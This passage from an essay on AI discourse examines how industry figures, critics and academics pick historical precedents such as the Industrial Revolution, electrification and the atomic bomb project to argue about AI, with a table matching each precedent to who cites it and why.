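Other critics complain that people in the industry exaggerate AI's importance. In *What They Don't Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School*, Naudé (2024) says there is no "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase the World Economic Forum popularised for AI and related technologies, and criticises the claim that it is inevitable and wonderful. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, written for The Indian Express by someone who works on AI policy at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, argues, as Ng does, that warnings of catastrophe help companies attract money.

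The Indian Express article is about apocalyptic warnings and human-like language rather than historical comparisons, but the same incentive applies. An investor who believes AI will be ten times the Industrial Revolution has reason to pay a lot for a share in it. But the charge does not explain everything companies do. Pausing training and shelving a new model, as OpenAI did in September 2026, costs money and pleases few investors.

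The same history can reassure or alarm people, depending on which part they hear. Hassabis uses the Industrial Revolution to emphasise the size of the coming change. The IMF (2025) used steam, electricity and computing in its magazine to suggest that AI's full economic impact would take time. The table gives examples of both uses.

| Part of the history | What listeners may conclude | Who has used it |
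|---|---|---|
| The size of the Industrial Revolution | AI is hugely valuable, and planning is urgent | Hassabis, who runs an AI company |
| Rising living standards over two centuries | The change will turn out well | Schlott, for the libertarian Cato Institute |
| The long wait for steam and electricity to pay off | There is time to adapt | IMF; Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Slow wage growth and lost trades | Workers need protection | Merchant, a critic of the industry |
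| The Moon landing | A large public programme can succeed | Chessen and Martell, both former officials |
| The atomic bomb project's success | The country must win a race | The US-China commission |
| The scientists' loss of control over the bomb | AI researchers could lose control too | Martin and Halina, both academics |

In these examples, people who want to build something mostly cite achievements, while critics and academics more often cite costs. Pethokoukis, who wants faster innovation but warns about Engels' pause, is an exception.

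Reassuring comparisons can serve commercial interests, just as exaggerated ones can. A company might cite the scale of the Industrial Revolution to attract investment and its eventual benefits to avoid regulation. These two uses are hard to reconcile, because a company that expects AI to transform the economy within ten years cannot promise people the generations that British workers had to adjust.

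People with nothing to sell also choose which precedents to cite. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) notes that several commentators have relied heavily on electrification as a precedent. He gives equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by a radical new technology, and to the gains from information technology, which faded after about ten years. A forecaster who compares AI to electrification should be able to explain why AI's gains would last longer than those from computers and the internet.
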